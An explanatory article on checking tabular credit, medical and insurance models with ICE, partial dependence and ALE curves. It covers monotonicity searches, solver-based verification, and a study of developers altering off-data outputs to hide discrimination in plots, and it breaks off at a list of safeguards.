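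*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a prostate cancer model trained on 68,345 cases. Its average curves changed direction for tumour stage and for the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood. Clinicians expected each curve to keep going in one direction. A second model that had to meet their expectations had the same AUC, 0.77, so the reversals weren't improving the first model's AUC, though this doesn't prove that the clinicians were right.

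Law and fairness are a third source of expectations. According to Koklev, European data-protection law obliges lenders to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This duty doesn't determine which way any curve should go, but a lender will struggle to explain a rejection to someone who would have been accepted with a lower income. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), the resulting rule in regulated credit scoring is that more exposure, such as a higher balance, must never lower the risk score. This protects borrowers from getting a higher risk score because they paid off debt. But *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that it doesn't make the model fair between groups, because two groups can both have monotonic curves while one group's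 curve is 0.10 lower throughout.

Some expectations concern two features at once. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, argue that a payment more than 60 days late should count more than one 30 to 59 days late. In their invented example, a model without interactions fits all the available data perfectly, but the data contain no borrower with one delay of each kind.

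| Delays over 60 days | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of 30 to 59 days | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True risk of default | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model's estimate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All of this model's single-feature curves rise, as they should. The fault appears only along the path in the table, which turns short delays into long ones. A borrower in the middle column could lower their estimated risk from 0.50 to 0.40 by waiting another month before paying.

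### Curves that should change direction

Some correct curves rise and fall. Koklev leaves age unconstrained because its relationship with credit risk is often U-shaped. In medicine, many quantities are dangerous at both extremes. Too little potassium in the blood can disturb the rhythm of the heart, and so can too much. Suppose a model gives these risks of death (again, the numbers are invented):

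| Potassium (mmol/L) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The closest monotonic curve to this one has a summed error of 0.037, about 15 times the error for the loan curve. A search for the least monotonic curve would therefore rank this one well above the loan curve, although the loan curve has a fault and this one looks sensible.

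A better expectation is a curve that falls and then rises. To score it, the analyst tries each possible turning point, fits a falling curve to the left of it and a rising curve to the right, and keeps the smallest total error. The potassium curve then scores zero, but so does any monotonic curve, because the turning point can be at either end of the path. A model that had learned only the danger of high potassium would pass unless the analyst also required the turning point to lie within the normal range, roughly 3.5 to 5.0.

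The expectation also has to account for which features stay fixed. Many credit models use both income and the ratio of debt to income. If income doubles while the ratio stays the same, debt doubles too, and it's no longer obvious that the applicant should get a better score. To test the claim that extra income never lowers the score, the analyst has to use a path that holds debt fixed by lowering the ratio as income rises.

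## How can a search find the curves most worth seeing?

The German loan data have 1,000 applicants and seven numeric features, which gives 7,000 single-feature curves, one for each combination of applicant and feature. At five seconds per plot, viewing them all would take almost ten hours. A computer can instead score every curve, and the analyst can look only at the few with the highest scores. At 20 queries per curve, scoring takes 140,000 queries, which is little computation for most models of this kind.

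Scoring everything becomes impractical once paths can mix features. If directions are 10 degrees apart, the 35 groups of three numeric features give about 11,000 directions for each applicant, or 11 million curves in all. Inouye and colleagues therefore treat the choice of curve as an optimization problem:

maximize score(*x*₀, *v*, *z*) over directions *v* and categories *z*

Here *x*₀ is the anchor point. As before, at most *k* ≤ 3 features may change in *v*, and at most one category may change in *z*. To search over anchors too, the analyst solves the problem for each applicant in a sample and keeps the highest score.

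The search can only try paths and compare their scores. It can't follow the slope uphill, as many optimization methods do, because a black box returns only outputs, and the output of a tree-based model has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

### Greedy coordinate pairs

Inouye and colleagues call their method greedy coordinate pairs. It is greedy because each step makes the best immediate improvement, regardless of the effect on later steps.

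1. Score the curve for each feature alone, and start with the direction *v* of the best one.
2. For every pair of features and every angle on a grid from 0 to 180 degrees, rotate *v* in the plane of those two features and score the new path. Skip any rotation that would make more than *k* features change.
3. Keep the rotation with the highest score, and repeat step 2 until *v* stops changing.
4. Try each allowed switch of category and keep the best. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither the direction nor the category changes.

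Rotating by an angle *θ* in the plane of features *i* and *j* replaces *v*ᵢ with *v*ᵢ cos *θ* − *v*ⱼ sin *θ*, and *v*ⱼ with *v*ᵢ sin *θ* + *v*ⱼ cos *θ*. The other features keep their rates of change, and the length of *v* stays the same.

The earlier model scores loans as 0.5 + 0.1*ab*, where *a* is income and *b* is loan length, both measured from the anchor. If the search starts by changing income alone, then *v* = (1, 0), and the table shows some of the rotations it would try. Each rotation's score is the mean squared difference between the model's output along the curve and its output at the anchor, using *t* = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

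| Angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Loan length | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0 |

The best rotation is 45 degrees, which raises both features at the same rate. (The scores repeat between 90 and 180 degrees, where one feature rises as the other falls.) A search in 30-degree steps would miss this rotation, and the best score it could find would be 0.013. Further rounds would not help, because two rotations by multiples of 30 degrees in the same plane add up to another multiple of 30.

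Greedy steps can also fail completely. Suppose the model were 0.5 + 0.1*abc*, with a third feature *c* also measured from the anchor. A path that changes only one or two of the features leaves *abc* at 0, so its curve is flat. A search that starts from a single feature can add only one more with each rotation, so every path it tries scores 0 and no step improves the score. A path that changes all three features would show a large effect. Restarting the search from a few random three-feature directions is a precaution that takes little compute.

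The method needs far fewer curves than a full grid. A rotation has an effect only if at least one of its two features is already changing, so with *d* features, of which at most *k* may change, there are fewer than *dk* useful pairs. Trying about *M* angles for each pair over *I* rounds takes at most about *dkMI* curves, and Inouye and colleagues describe the computation required in the same way. With 20 features, three allowed to change, steps of 10 degrees and five rounds, the method needs 5,400 curves per anchor, while a full grid over all groups of three would need about 370,000.

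### How well the search works

In one test, Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest on the loan data and compared the search with 10,000 random directions that each changed at most three features. The search found a curve with a score of 0.0016, while the best random direction scored 0.0007. If the scores are based on squared loss, they correspond to typical departures of about 0.040 and 0.026 in the model's output.

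Random directions are a weak baseline, though. A random mix of three features almost never comes close to changing just one of them, so random sampling will probably miss the most unusual curve if it lies near a single feature. The search tries single-feature curves in its first step, and a comparison with the best of these would have shown how much the rotations add.

The second test used artificial models with known right answers. Each model had non-monotonic behaviour built in along chosen directions, using random polynomials, and the test checked whether the search found the highest-scoring curve. It did so in 100% of simulations with one feature, 97% with two and 98% with three. In the few failures, the best curve was hard to identify, for example because it was almost constant. These results show that the search works when the right direction clearly stands out. The models were chosen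 so that this direction scored above a threshold and the others scored close to zero, and a real model may not have such a gap.

### Five models of German credit

The previous section's comparison of five loan models (a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, a support vector machine and a neural network) used a simpler search. Inouye and colleagues trained the models on only the seven numeric features, drew 100 applicants at random as anchors, and allowed one feature to change at a time. That makes 700 possible curves per model, few enough to score every one, so the result doesn't depend on the rotations.

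The finding that only gradient boosting was nearly monotonic comes from the 2019 version of their paper. The 2020 version also calls the random forest nearly monotonic. Retraining the models or sampling different applicants can change which curve is worst, so gradient boosting's advantage over the random forest is uncertain.

Koklev reports a 30% default rate in these data, so predicting that every borrower will repay would be right 70% of the time, compared with about 62% for the five models. Unless Inouye and colleagues balanced the classes before testing, none of the five models is more accurate than that rule. The experiment illustrates how to compare models, but a lender would have little reason to use any of them.

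### The worst curve and the typical curve

A search returns an extreme curve, chosen because it is unlike the others. Suppose one model has 700 curves, of which one falls by 0.15 and the other 699 never fall, while another model has 700 curves that all fall by 0.10. Plotting the worst curve from each would make the first model look worse, although most lenders would prefer it.

A deterministic model returns the same outputs for the same inputs, so an extreme curve stays just as extreme when the analyst recomputes it. In many other fields, an extreme result shrinks when someone repeats the measurement, because luck helped to make it extreme. The selected curve is therefore good evidence of how the model treats that applicant, but poor evidence of how it treats anyone else.

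The analyst can find out how common a fault is by drawing a fresh random sample of applicants and counting how many of their curves dip in the same place. If the worst curve dips between 20 and 25 months of loan length, and 3 of 500 new applicants have a similar dip there, the fault is real but rare. Showing a histogram of all the scores next to the worst curve is also useful, and takes little extra work once the computer has scored the curves.

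Sample size matters when comparing two extremes. Inouye and colleagues imagined a bank that had lent to high-income customers and wanted to know whether its model would also work for low-income ones. They trained a neural network on one part of the German data, where it was 80% accurate, and found it was 76% accurate on the other part. They then compared the least monotonic curve they found in each group. The two curves looked about equally bad, which made them more confident in using the model on the new group.

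They had actually split the data by loan size. The "high-income" group was the 884 people who borrowed more than 1,000 marks, and the "low-income" group was the 116 who borrowed 1,000 or less. People with high incomes can take small loans, so the result shows little about low-income customers.

The comparison is also uneven, because the worst curve among 884 applicants tends to be more extreme than the worst among 116. If 1% of applicants in both groups had a badly behaved curve, the larger group would almost certainly include at least one, while the smaller group would have only a 69% chance of including one. If the worst curves in the two groups are equally bad, such curves could therefore be more common among small loans. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 116 applicants from the larger group and record the worst curve each time.

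### Finding falls with a decision tree and a solver

A different kind of search looks for any violation of a rule instead of the largest one. In *verification-based testing*, which Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, introduced, the analyst builds a simple copy of the black box and looks for faults in the copy. It works as follows:

1. Query the black box on many inputs, mostly random ones, and train a decision tree to imitate its answers.
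2. Translate the tree into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The conditions describe two inputs that are identical except that the second has a higher value of the chosen feature and a lower output.
3. If the solver finds such a pair, use it to generate more pairs, for example by forbidding the values already found or by reversing one of the tests in the tree.
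4. Try the pairs on the black box. If its output also falls, the fault is confirmed.
5. If none of the pairs is confirmed, add the black box's answers to the training data, train the tree again and return to step 2.

Their small example has five bank customers. A model uses each customer's income and the length of their current contract to decide whether to offer no loan, a medium one or a high one. In the five cases, customers with longer contracts never get smaller loans. The following tree predicts all five correctly.

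| | Income below 30 | Income from 30 to below 50 | Income of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract below 10 | No loan | High | High |
| Contract of 10 or more | Medium | Medium | High |

At an income of 30, lengthening the contract from 9 to 10 lowers the loan from high to medium. The solver finds this pair directly from the thresholds in the tree, without querying a fine grid of inputs.

Sharma and Wehrheim also allow several features to rise together. If the output then falls, at least one single-feature curve must fall too. For example, the loan drops from high to medium when the income rises from 30 to 40 and the contract from 9 to 10. Raising the income first leaves the loan at high, so the drop comes from raising the contract. With only a few more queries, the analyst can check the intermediate steps and find a curve to plot.

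The method found violations in 68 of the 90 models tested, which were made by training nine kinds of model on ten data sets. Adaptive random testing, which spreads random pairs widely over the input space, found violations in 58, and a standard tool for testing software with random inputs found them in 42. The new method was also the fastest on every model.

Some of these violations were easy to find without a search. The method reported violations in eight of the ten logistic regressions. With two classes, a logistic regression's curve for any feature goes steadily in one direction, so a violation means only that the direction is the opposite of what the tester expected. The tester could see that by reading the model's coefficients.

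The most surprising violations were in LightGBM, a gradient boosting library that can force predictions to rise with chosen features. Sharma and Wehrheim used this option, but in two of the ten models their method still found predictions that fell as one of these features rose. Neither random method found any.

Later work extended the approach to other rules. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) presented *MLCheck*, which lets the tester write the rule and choose a decision tree or a neural network as the copy. They used it to test, among other things, whether changing only a person's sex or race changed a decision. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) presents a language for rules that compare any number of inputs, including rules for monotonicity, fairness and robustness.

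### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is monotonic. The random methods found falls in nine models where verification-based testing had found none. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the decision trees imitated those models poorly. In seven of the 90 models, the first tree was already monotonic, so the search stopped at once, even though the black box could still have had a fall.

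The more likely a search was to find a fault, the stronger the evidence when it finds none. An analyst can measure this likelihood by planting a fault and running the search several times. For example, a small wrapper around the model could subtract 0.10 from the score of anyone with an income between 43 and 45 thousand and a loan longer than four years. If the search finds the planted dip in only three of ten runs, its failure to find anything in the original model is weak evidence that the model has no such fault. This method works only for the kinds of fault that someone thinks to plant.

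If we know a limit on a curve's slope, a finite number of queries can guarantee that the curve never falls by more than a certain amount. Suppose the score can never change by more than 0.01 per thousand of income, and queries one thousand apart never show a fall. The curve can still rise and fall slightly between queries, but no fall anywhere along it can exceed 0.01. This guarantee covers one applicant's curve, and extending it to the whole input space would take a grid in every dimension, which is impractical with more than a few features. The method also fails for tree-based models, because their outputs jump.

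### Proofs for trees and neural networks

Someone with access to the model's structure can sometimes answer the question completely. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and described each site with four features, including the strength of the shaking. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.

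The first model had 100 trees and an accuracy of 82.5%. A solver found a site where increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 *g* (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity) lowered the model's output by 0.15 on the log-odds scale. Kumar then trained a version with built-in constraints on three features, and the solver proved that the new model's output never fell with stronger shaking in the range of inputs considered.

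Checking the full model took 480 seconds, while checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree ever falls, the model can't fall either, because its output is the sum of its trees. But a fall in one tree doesn't prove that the model falls, since another tree may rise by more at the same threshold.

The proof also doesn't rule out other kinds of error, because a monotonic constraint controls only the direction of a curve, not its height. The constrained model still predicted sliding at a site where the groundwater was just over five metres deep, although Kumar had specified that it should never do so at depths greater than five metres.

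Large tree ensembles can take too long to check exactly. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents a method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer while it runs. An analyst who wants to know how far a score can fall might stop early and learn that the largest fall is between 0.03 and 0.08. A lender who can tolerate a fall of 0.10 needs no further computation.

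Monotonicity is harder to check in neural networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that the check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from units that output either zero or a positive weighted sum. A fall in the output is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out falls in every network.

Wurm's proof shows why by constructing a network in which one feature's curve falls only if the other inputs are close to a solution of a logical puzzle. A puzzle with 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion combinations, and perhaps only one is a solution, so a random sample of curves would almost certainly include none that fall. A method that could always decide quickly whether such a network is monotonic could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. Trained networks may be much easier to check than this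 worst case, and Wurm notes that existing programs for checking a network's robustness can also check monotonicity.

### Monotonicity by construction

The alternative is to build a model that cannot break the rule. Wurm considers this a reasonable response to the difficulty of checking, because the design guarantees the rule. The simplest way to do this in a neural network is to allow no negative weights and to use only units whose output never falls as their input rises. Each layer then preserves the order of its inputs, so the whole network does too.

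With ReLU units this design is too restrictive. The network's curves can only get steeper, so it cannot learn that extra income matters less when an applicant already earns a lot. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that networks that alternate between units that level off on the left and units that level off on the right can approximate any monotonic function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for its Max-Monotone Networks.

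Another approach trains an ordinary network and then checks it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) adds a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction at random inputs. After training, a solver checks the network, and if the network fails, training starts again with a larger penalty. The check is necessary because the penalty acts only at sampled points. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that networks trained with a penalty alone still violated monotonicity.

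One of the two methods in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) also aims to correct the outputs of a finished model. A simple correction replaces each output with the highest output at that value of the feature or any lower one. The loan curve 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.50, 0.45 would become 0.20, 0.35, 0.35, 0.50, 0.50. This is easy for the plotted points of one curve, but correcting the outputs between them requires the true maximum over all lower incomes, which again takes a solver or some other guarantee.

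The loss in accuracy from the constraints varies widely. In Koklev's credit models, AUC never fell by more than 2.9%, but the effect on the predicted probabilities could be larger. On the Polish company accounts, the mean squared error of those probabilities rose by about 13%, which matters to a lender who uses them to set interest rates. In Kumar's earthquake models, the constraints lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%.

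A monotonicity guarantee covers only the features the model receives. If a program first turns a borrower's payment history into a few summary numbers, the guarantee extends to the history only if each number also moves in the right direction when a balance rises. An average or a maximum never falls when a balance rises, so a constrained model that uses them is monotonic in the original balances. The change from last month's balance to this month's can break the guarantee, because it falls when last month's balance rises.

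The two faulty LightGBM models are a reason to test even a model with built-in constraints, because software can implement a sound design incorrectly. For a model that adds up its trees' outputs, a tree-by-tree check like Kumar's can be fast enough to repeat after every retraining.

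## What does a curve show where there are no data?

The searches and proofs described so far treat all inputs within the features' ranges alike, including combinations that never occur. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) uses French car insurance records in which one driver is 59 years old and has held a licence for 41 years. An analyst draws this driver's curve for age by changing the age and keeping the other features fixed. At age 20, the driver would have obtained the licence 21 years before being born. The model still returns an expected number of claims, and the curve shows that number exactly.

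A 20-year-old driver cannot have held a licence for 41 years, but a check of each feature's range would not flag this input, because each value occurs in some drivers. A path can produce impossible combinations like this whenever it changes one feature and fixes others that normally change with it.

Training puts almost no limit on a model's output for inputs unlike any training case, because those inputs contribute nothing to the error that training reduces. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well and disagree by any amount on such inputs. Their outputs there depend largely on the type of model. A decision tree returns the value of whichever leaf covers the empty region, while a neural network may continue a trend far beyond the training cases.

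### A deep U that no real case follows

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and never differ by more than 0.01. A trained model returns

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 100(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

For real cases the last term is at most 0.01, so the output is close to 2*x*₁ and runs from about 0 to 2. Partial dependence, the average of all the ICE curves, sets *x*₁ to *t* in every case but leaves *x*₂ where it was. The average of *x*₂ is 1/2, and the average of (*t* − *x*₂)² is (*t* − 1/2)² + 1/12, so

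PD(*t*) = *t* + 1/2 + 100[(*t* − 1/2)² + 1/12]

| *t* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 33.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 34.8 |
| Average output of real cases with *x*₁ near *t* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The plot is a deep U, and even its lowest point is more than four times the largest output for any real case. At most 2% of the inputs in each average have an *x*₂ within 0.01 of *t*, so the plot almost entirely shows how the model behaves where there are no data.

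Changing the 100 to −100 would alter the model's output for real cases by at most 0.02, so the two models would have nearly the same test accuracy. But the change would turn the U upside down, with values of −32.8, −7.3 and −31.8 at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Models trained in the ordinary way have the same problem. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases with two features scattered closely around the line *x*₁ = *x*₂ and a true response of *x*₁ + *x*₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data, but its partial dependence on *x*₁ was much too high at low values. Partial dependence at a low *x*₁ averages the tree's outputs over all the observed values of *x*₂, including high ones. No cases combined a low *x*₁ with a high *x*₂, and the tree's outputs for those inputs were far too high.

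Apley then added noise to the response and trained a neural network on each of 50 new data sets. In cross-validation the networks explained about 97% of the variance, roughly the most possible given the noise. Partial dependence was still too inaccurate to be of much use in many of the runs, so high accuracy does not prevent this problem.

### Accumulated local effects

The simplest way to avoid regions without data is to average the model's outputs over the real cases whose *x*₁ is near *t*. In the example this gives a line with a slope of 2, as in the last row of the table. But *x*₂ rises with *x*₁ in the data, so the line shows their combined effect as if it were the effect of *x*₁ alone. Apley compares this with leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

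Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by averaging changes in the output instead of the output itself:

1. Divide the range of the feature into narrow intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model with the feature at the lower end and at the upper end, keeping the case's other values, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences over the cases in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

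If interval *k* runs from *z*ₖ₋₁ to *z*ₖ and contains *n*ₖ cases, its average difference is

Δₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σ [*f*(*z*ₖ, *c*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)]

where the sum covers only the cases in that interval and *c*ᵢ stands for the other features of case *i*. The height of the curve at *z*ₖ is Δ₁ + … + Δₖ, minus a constant that makes the curve average zero over the data.

The next table applies steps 2 and 3 to the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, using three cases in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal.

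| Both features of the case | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with *x*₁ set to 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| Output with *x*₁ set to 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Difference | +0.70 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

The average difference is 0.10. In general, a case with *x*₂ in an interval of width *h* and midpoint *m* has a difference of *h* + 200*h*(*m* − *x*₂). The second term averages to zero if the cases are spread evenly over the interval, which leaves *h*. Ten intervals of width 0.1 therefore add up to a rise of 1 between 0 and 1, and the ALE curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 instead of a U. This slope matches the *x*₁ term in the formula.

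The ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 of Apley's runs with neural networks. ALE also takes only two queries per case, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence at 50 values takes 50.

### Where accumulated local effects fall short

The width of the intervals is a compromise. Wide intervals move cases further from their real values and smooth over any bend in the curve within an interval. Narrow intervals contain few cases, so each average is noisy, and the errors build up along the curve. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) shows both problems on 60 simulated cases with a feature whose effect is a wave over the left half of its range and flat over the right half. Five intervals distorted the wave, while 50 gave a very noisy curve. The paper's method chooses the widths automatically, keeping the slopes within each interval as similar as it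 can while requiring a minimum number of cases in each. On these data it used six intervals for the wave and one for the flat half.

Opposite effects cancel in an ALE curve, as they do in partial dependence. Gkolemis and colleagues show this with a function from the section on sensitivity analysis, *y* = 0.2*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + 10*x*₂*s*, where *s* is 1 if *x*₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. The ALE curve for *x*₂ is flat, but they add a band showing how much the slopes vary from case to case, which reveals the two opposite groups.

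They then wrongly conclude that *x*₃ is unrelated to the output, because its curve is flat and its band has no width. But when *x*₂ = 1, moving *x*₃ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 10. Their version doesn't detect this because it measures the slope at each case's own position, and the slope for *x*₃ is zero everywhere except at the jump. Apley's version compares the two ends of an interval, so the interval containing zero would show differences between −10 and 10. These differences would still average about zero, but their spread would reveal the jump. For models with sudden jumps, including all tree-based models, differences are safer than slopes.

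An ALE curve has no anchor point either, so it can't be read as the curve of a particular case. One example is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where the two features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation *ρ*. Each case's own curve for *x*₁ is a straight line with slope *x*₂. Among cases with *x*₁ = *z*, the average slope is *ρz*, and accumulating these slopes gives *ρ*(*x*₁² − 1)/2. (The 2016 paper omits the division by 2.) With *ρ* = 0.8, the ALE curve falls from 1.2 at *x*₁ = −2 to −0.4 at 0 and rises back to 1.2 at 2, although every case's own curve is straight. The left side comes mostly from cases with negative *x*₂ and the right side mostly from cases with positive *x*₂.

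In this example, partial dependence is zero everywhere, which is hardly more informative. Apley considers it unclear which of the two curves is more meaningful and advises looking at the interaction itself. As with partial dependence, a fall within a single interval of the ALE curve still refutes a claim of monotonicity.

The method also depends on how the model responds when *x*₁ moves slightly away from *x*₂, and the data may barely determine this. The models *x*₁ + *x*₂, 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂ differ by at most 0.02 on every real case in the example, but their ALE slopes for *x*₁ are 1, 2 and 0. Each curve describes its own model correctly, but the data give little reason to prefer one model to another.

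### Cutting the path short

A single diagnostic curve can stay within the data if its path stops where the data run out. Inouye and colleagues consider some combinations of input values not worth plotting, such as a high income together with social security benefits. They fit a density model, which estimates how common each combination is, and end the path where the density falls below a threshold.

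In the two-feature example, the full path for *x*₁ through the anchor (0.5, 0.5) runs from 0 to 1, and the output along it falls from 25.5 to about 1, then rises to 26.5. Real cases with *x*₂ = 0.5 have an *x*₁ between 0.49 and 0.51, so a good density model would cut the path to about that range, where the output stays between 1.00 and 1.02.

The short curve is realistic but shows so little that a reader might conclude *x*₁ hardly matters. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the same effect in importance scores that vary a feature only within values that are realistic given the other features. In a linear model where *x*₁ has the coefficient *β*, one such score is *β*²(1 − *ρ*²). When the correlation *ρ* is 0.95, this is less than a tenth of *β*², so an uncorrelated feature with a much smaller coefficient can rank higher. Zhu and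 Apley instead add up each case's local changes along a path through the data before any averaging. This gives a collection of curves instead of one, and the variance of these curves measures the feature's importance.

Another option is to change both features together. The line *x*₁ = *x*₂ stays on the data throughout, and the output rises steadily from 0 to 2 along it. This curve shows how the model responds to changes that occur in the data, but it cannot separate the two features' contributions.

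Where to cut the curve depends on how well the density model fits the data. Inouye and colleagues used a multivariate Gaussian, though they mention more flexible models as an alternative. A Gaussian assumes that the data form a single oval cloud, densest in the middle. If the realistic inputs lie on a circle, as in the earlier example of a latent path, a Gaussian fitted to them has its highest density at the empty centre. The analyst must also choose the threshold, for instance the density that 99% of the training cases exceed. A less drastic option is to keep the whole curve and draw the off-data part as a dashed line.

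### Leaving the data on purpose

Inouye and colleagues also describe the opposite aim of finding out what a model does with inputs unlike its training data. They recommend this for detecting bias and checking how a model handles rare, confusing or adversarial inputs. In their stop-sign experiment, for example, a strict density limit would have ended the rotation path soon after it started and hidden the failure in the middle. Real road signs can hang crooked, and the network would still have to classify them.

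The right aim depends on whether the model could receive such an input in use. A lender who wants to know how a model treats its present applicants should use short paths or ALE curves, which stay close to the data. A lender who is about to enter a new market, or is worried about fraudulent applications, should also look beyond the data. Zhu and Apley point out that combinations that are rare today may become common if someone starts to control separately two features that used to move together. For example, if a bank that has given long loans only to high earners starts offering them to everyone, data will soon appear in a region that had none.

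Some inputs can arise only by mistake, such as a 20-year-old with 41 years of driving experience. No premium is correct for this person, so the shape of the curve there means little, and it is more important to check that the system rejects the form.

Judging a curve where there are no data also requires a stated expectation of what the output should be, and sometimes there is none. For the deep U, nobody can say what the output should be when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1. The curve still shows that the model would return 101 there, which may be reason enough to add a check on incoming data.

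### Rebuilding a model from its curves

If a set of curves describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to predict the model's outputs from the curves alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use this as a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. For each new case, they read each feature's curve at that case's value, add the readings, and compare the sum with the model's output. The score is *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

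In the two-feature example, adding the ALE curves for *x*₁ and *x*₂ to the average output gives 2*x*₁, so the test's *R*² is almost exactly 1. The partial dependence curves give about 33 where the model returns 0 and about −16 where it returns 1, and their *R*² is about −666.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best summary of the model among summaries without interactions. Rescaling each curve by its own factor then cannot improve *R*², so an improvement suggests that the features depend on each other. They tested this on simulated data with eight features and 2,000 cases, setting the correlation between every pair of features to a chosen value. The table gives the relative improvement in *R*² from rescaling.

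| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the curves without rescaling scored 0.885 for gradient boosting and 0.905 for the random forest, but only 0.541 for the neural network and 0.623 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the gap comes from how the models behave away from the data. Tree ensembles return values they learned from real cases, so their outputs stay on a sensible scale, while smooth models can extrapolate to very high or low values. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the deep U, where a smooth squared term grows far beyond any real output. However,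 Apley's decision tree shows that outputs on a sensible scale can still be wrong.

They also compared four methods on 13 real data sets. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, scored 0.798 after they averaged its results into curves. ALE scored 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets. It scored slightly lower on all five simulated designs with independent features, as the theory predicts.

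Surprisingly, ALE did no better than partial dependence, since the difference of 0.011 is well within chance. Selbæk and Hammer think that ALE may gain from avoiding off-data inputs but lose about as much where features interact, though they have not tested this. They also excluded one data set because partial dependence did so badly on a single model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure, so the comparison probably makes partial dependence look better than it is.

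They estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers *R*² by 1% to 2% for correlations typical of real data, but their own results suggest a larger loss. On the 13 real data sets, rescaling raised the score for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%.

The test takes its cases from the same source as the training data, so curves score well when they describe the model's behaviour on such data. A partial dependence plot scores worse if it accurately shows strange behaviour where there are no data. The test is the right way to choose a plot that describes how a model treats its usual cases, but not one meant to expose failures on unusual inputs.

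### Altering the model behind the plot

A model's outputs for inputs unlike the data hardly affect its accuracy, so a dishonest developer can change them to make a plot look better. Xin and colleagues showed how this could hide discrimination. Their altered model first checks whether an input looks like a real case. If it does, the model returns the original prediction. Otherwise, it returns a substitute value chosen to give the partial dependence plot the desired shape.

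Suppose the model's average output for realistic inputs at a certain age is 0.50, and the developer wants the plot to show 0.30. If 60% of the inputs in the average are unrealistic, the developer can make the model output about 0.17 for those inputs, since 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.17 is about 0.30. The model's outputs for real people of that age stay the same.

Using about 100,000 insurance records, Xin and colleagues largely flattened the plots for the driver's age and the car's value. Age had a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver had held a licence, which leaves a large region without data to exploit. They did the same for age and race in a model trained on about 5,800 defendants from the COMPAS data, where the strongest correlation with age was only 0.58 in absolute value.

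The attack worked without strong correlations between features. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it roughly flattened the plot of a feature that mattered and produced a rising plot for one that had no effect. The altered model classified 92% of real cases as real and kept its original predictions for them. The other 8% could receive substitute predictions, some of them extreme, so the attack may be detectable from the model's errors. Classifying more of the real cases correctly generally made the misleading plots less convincing.

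They propose several safeguards:

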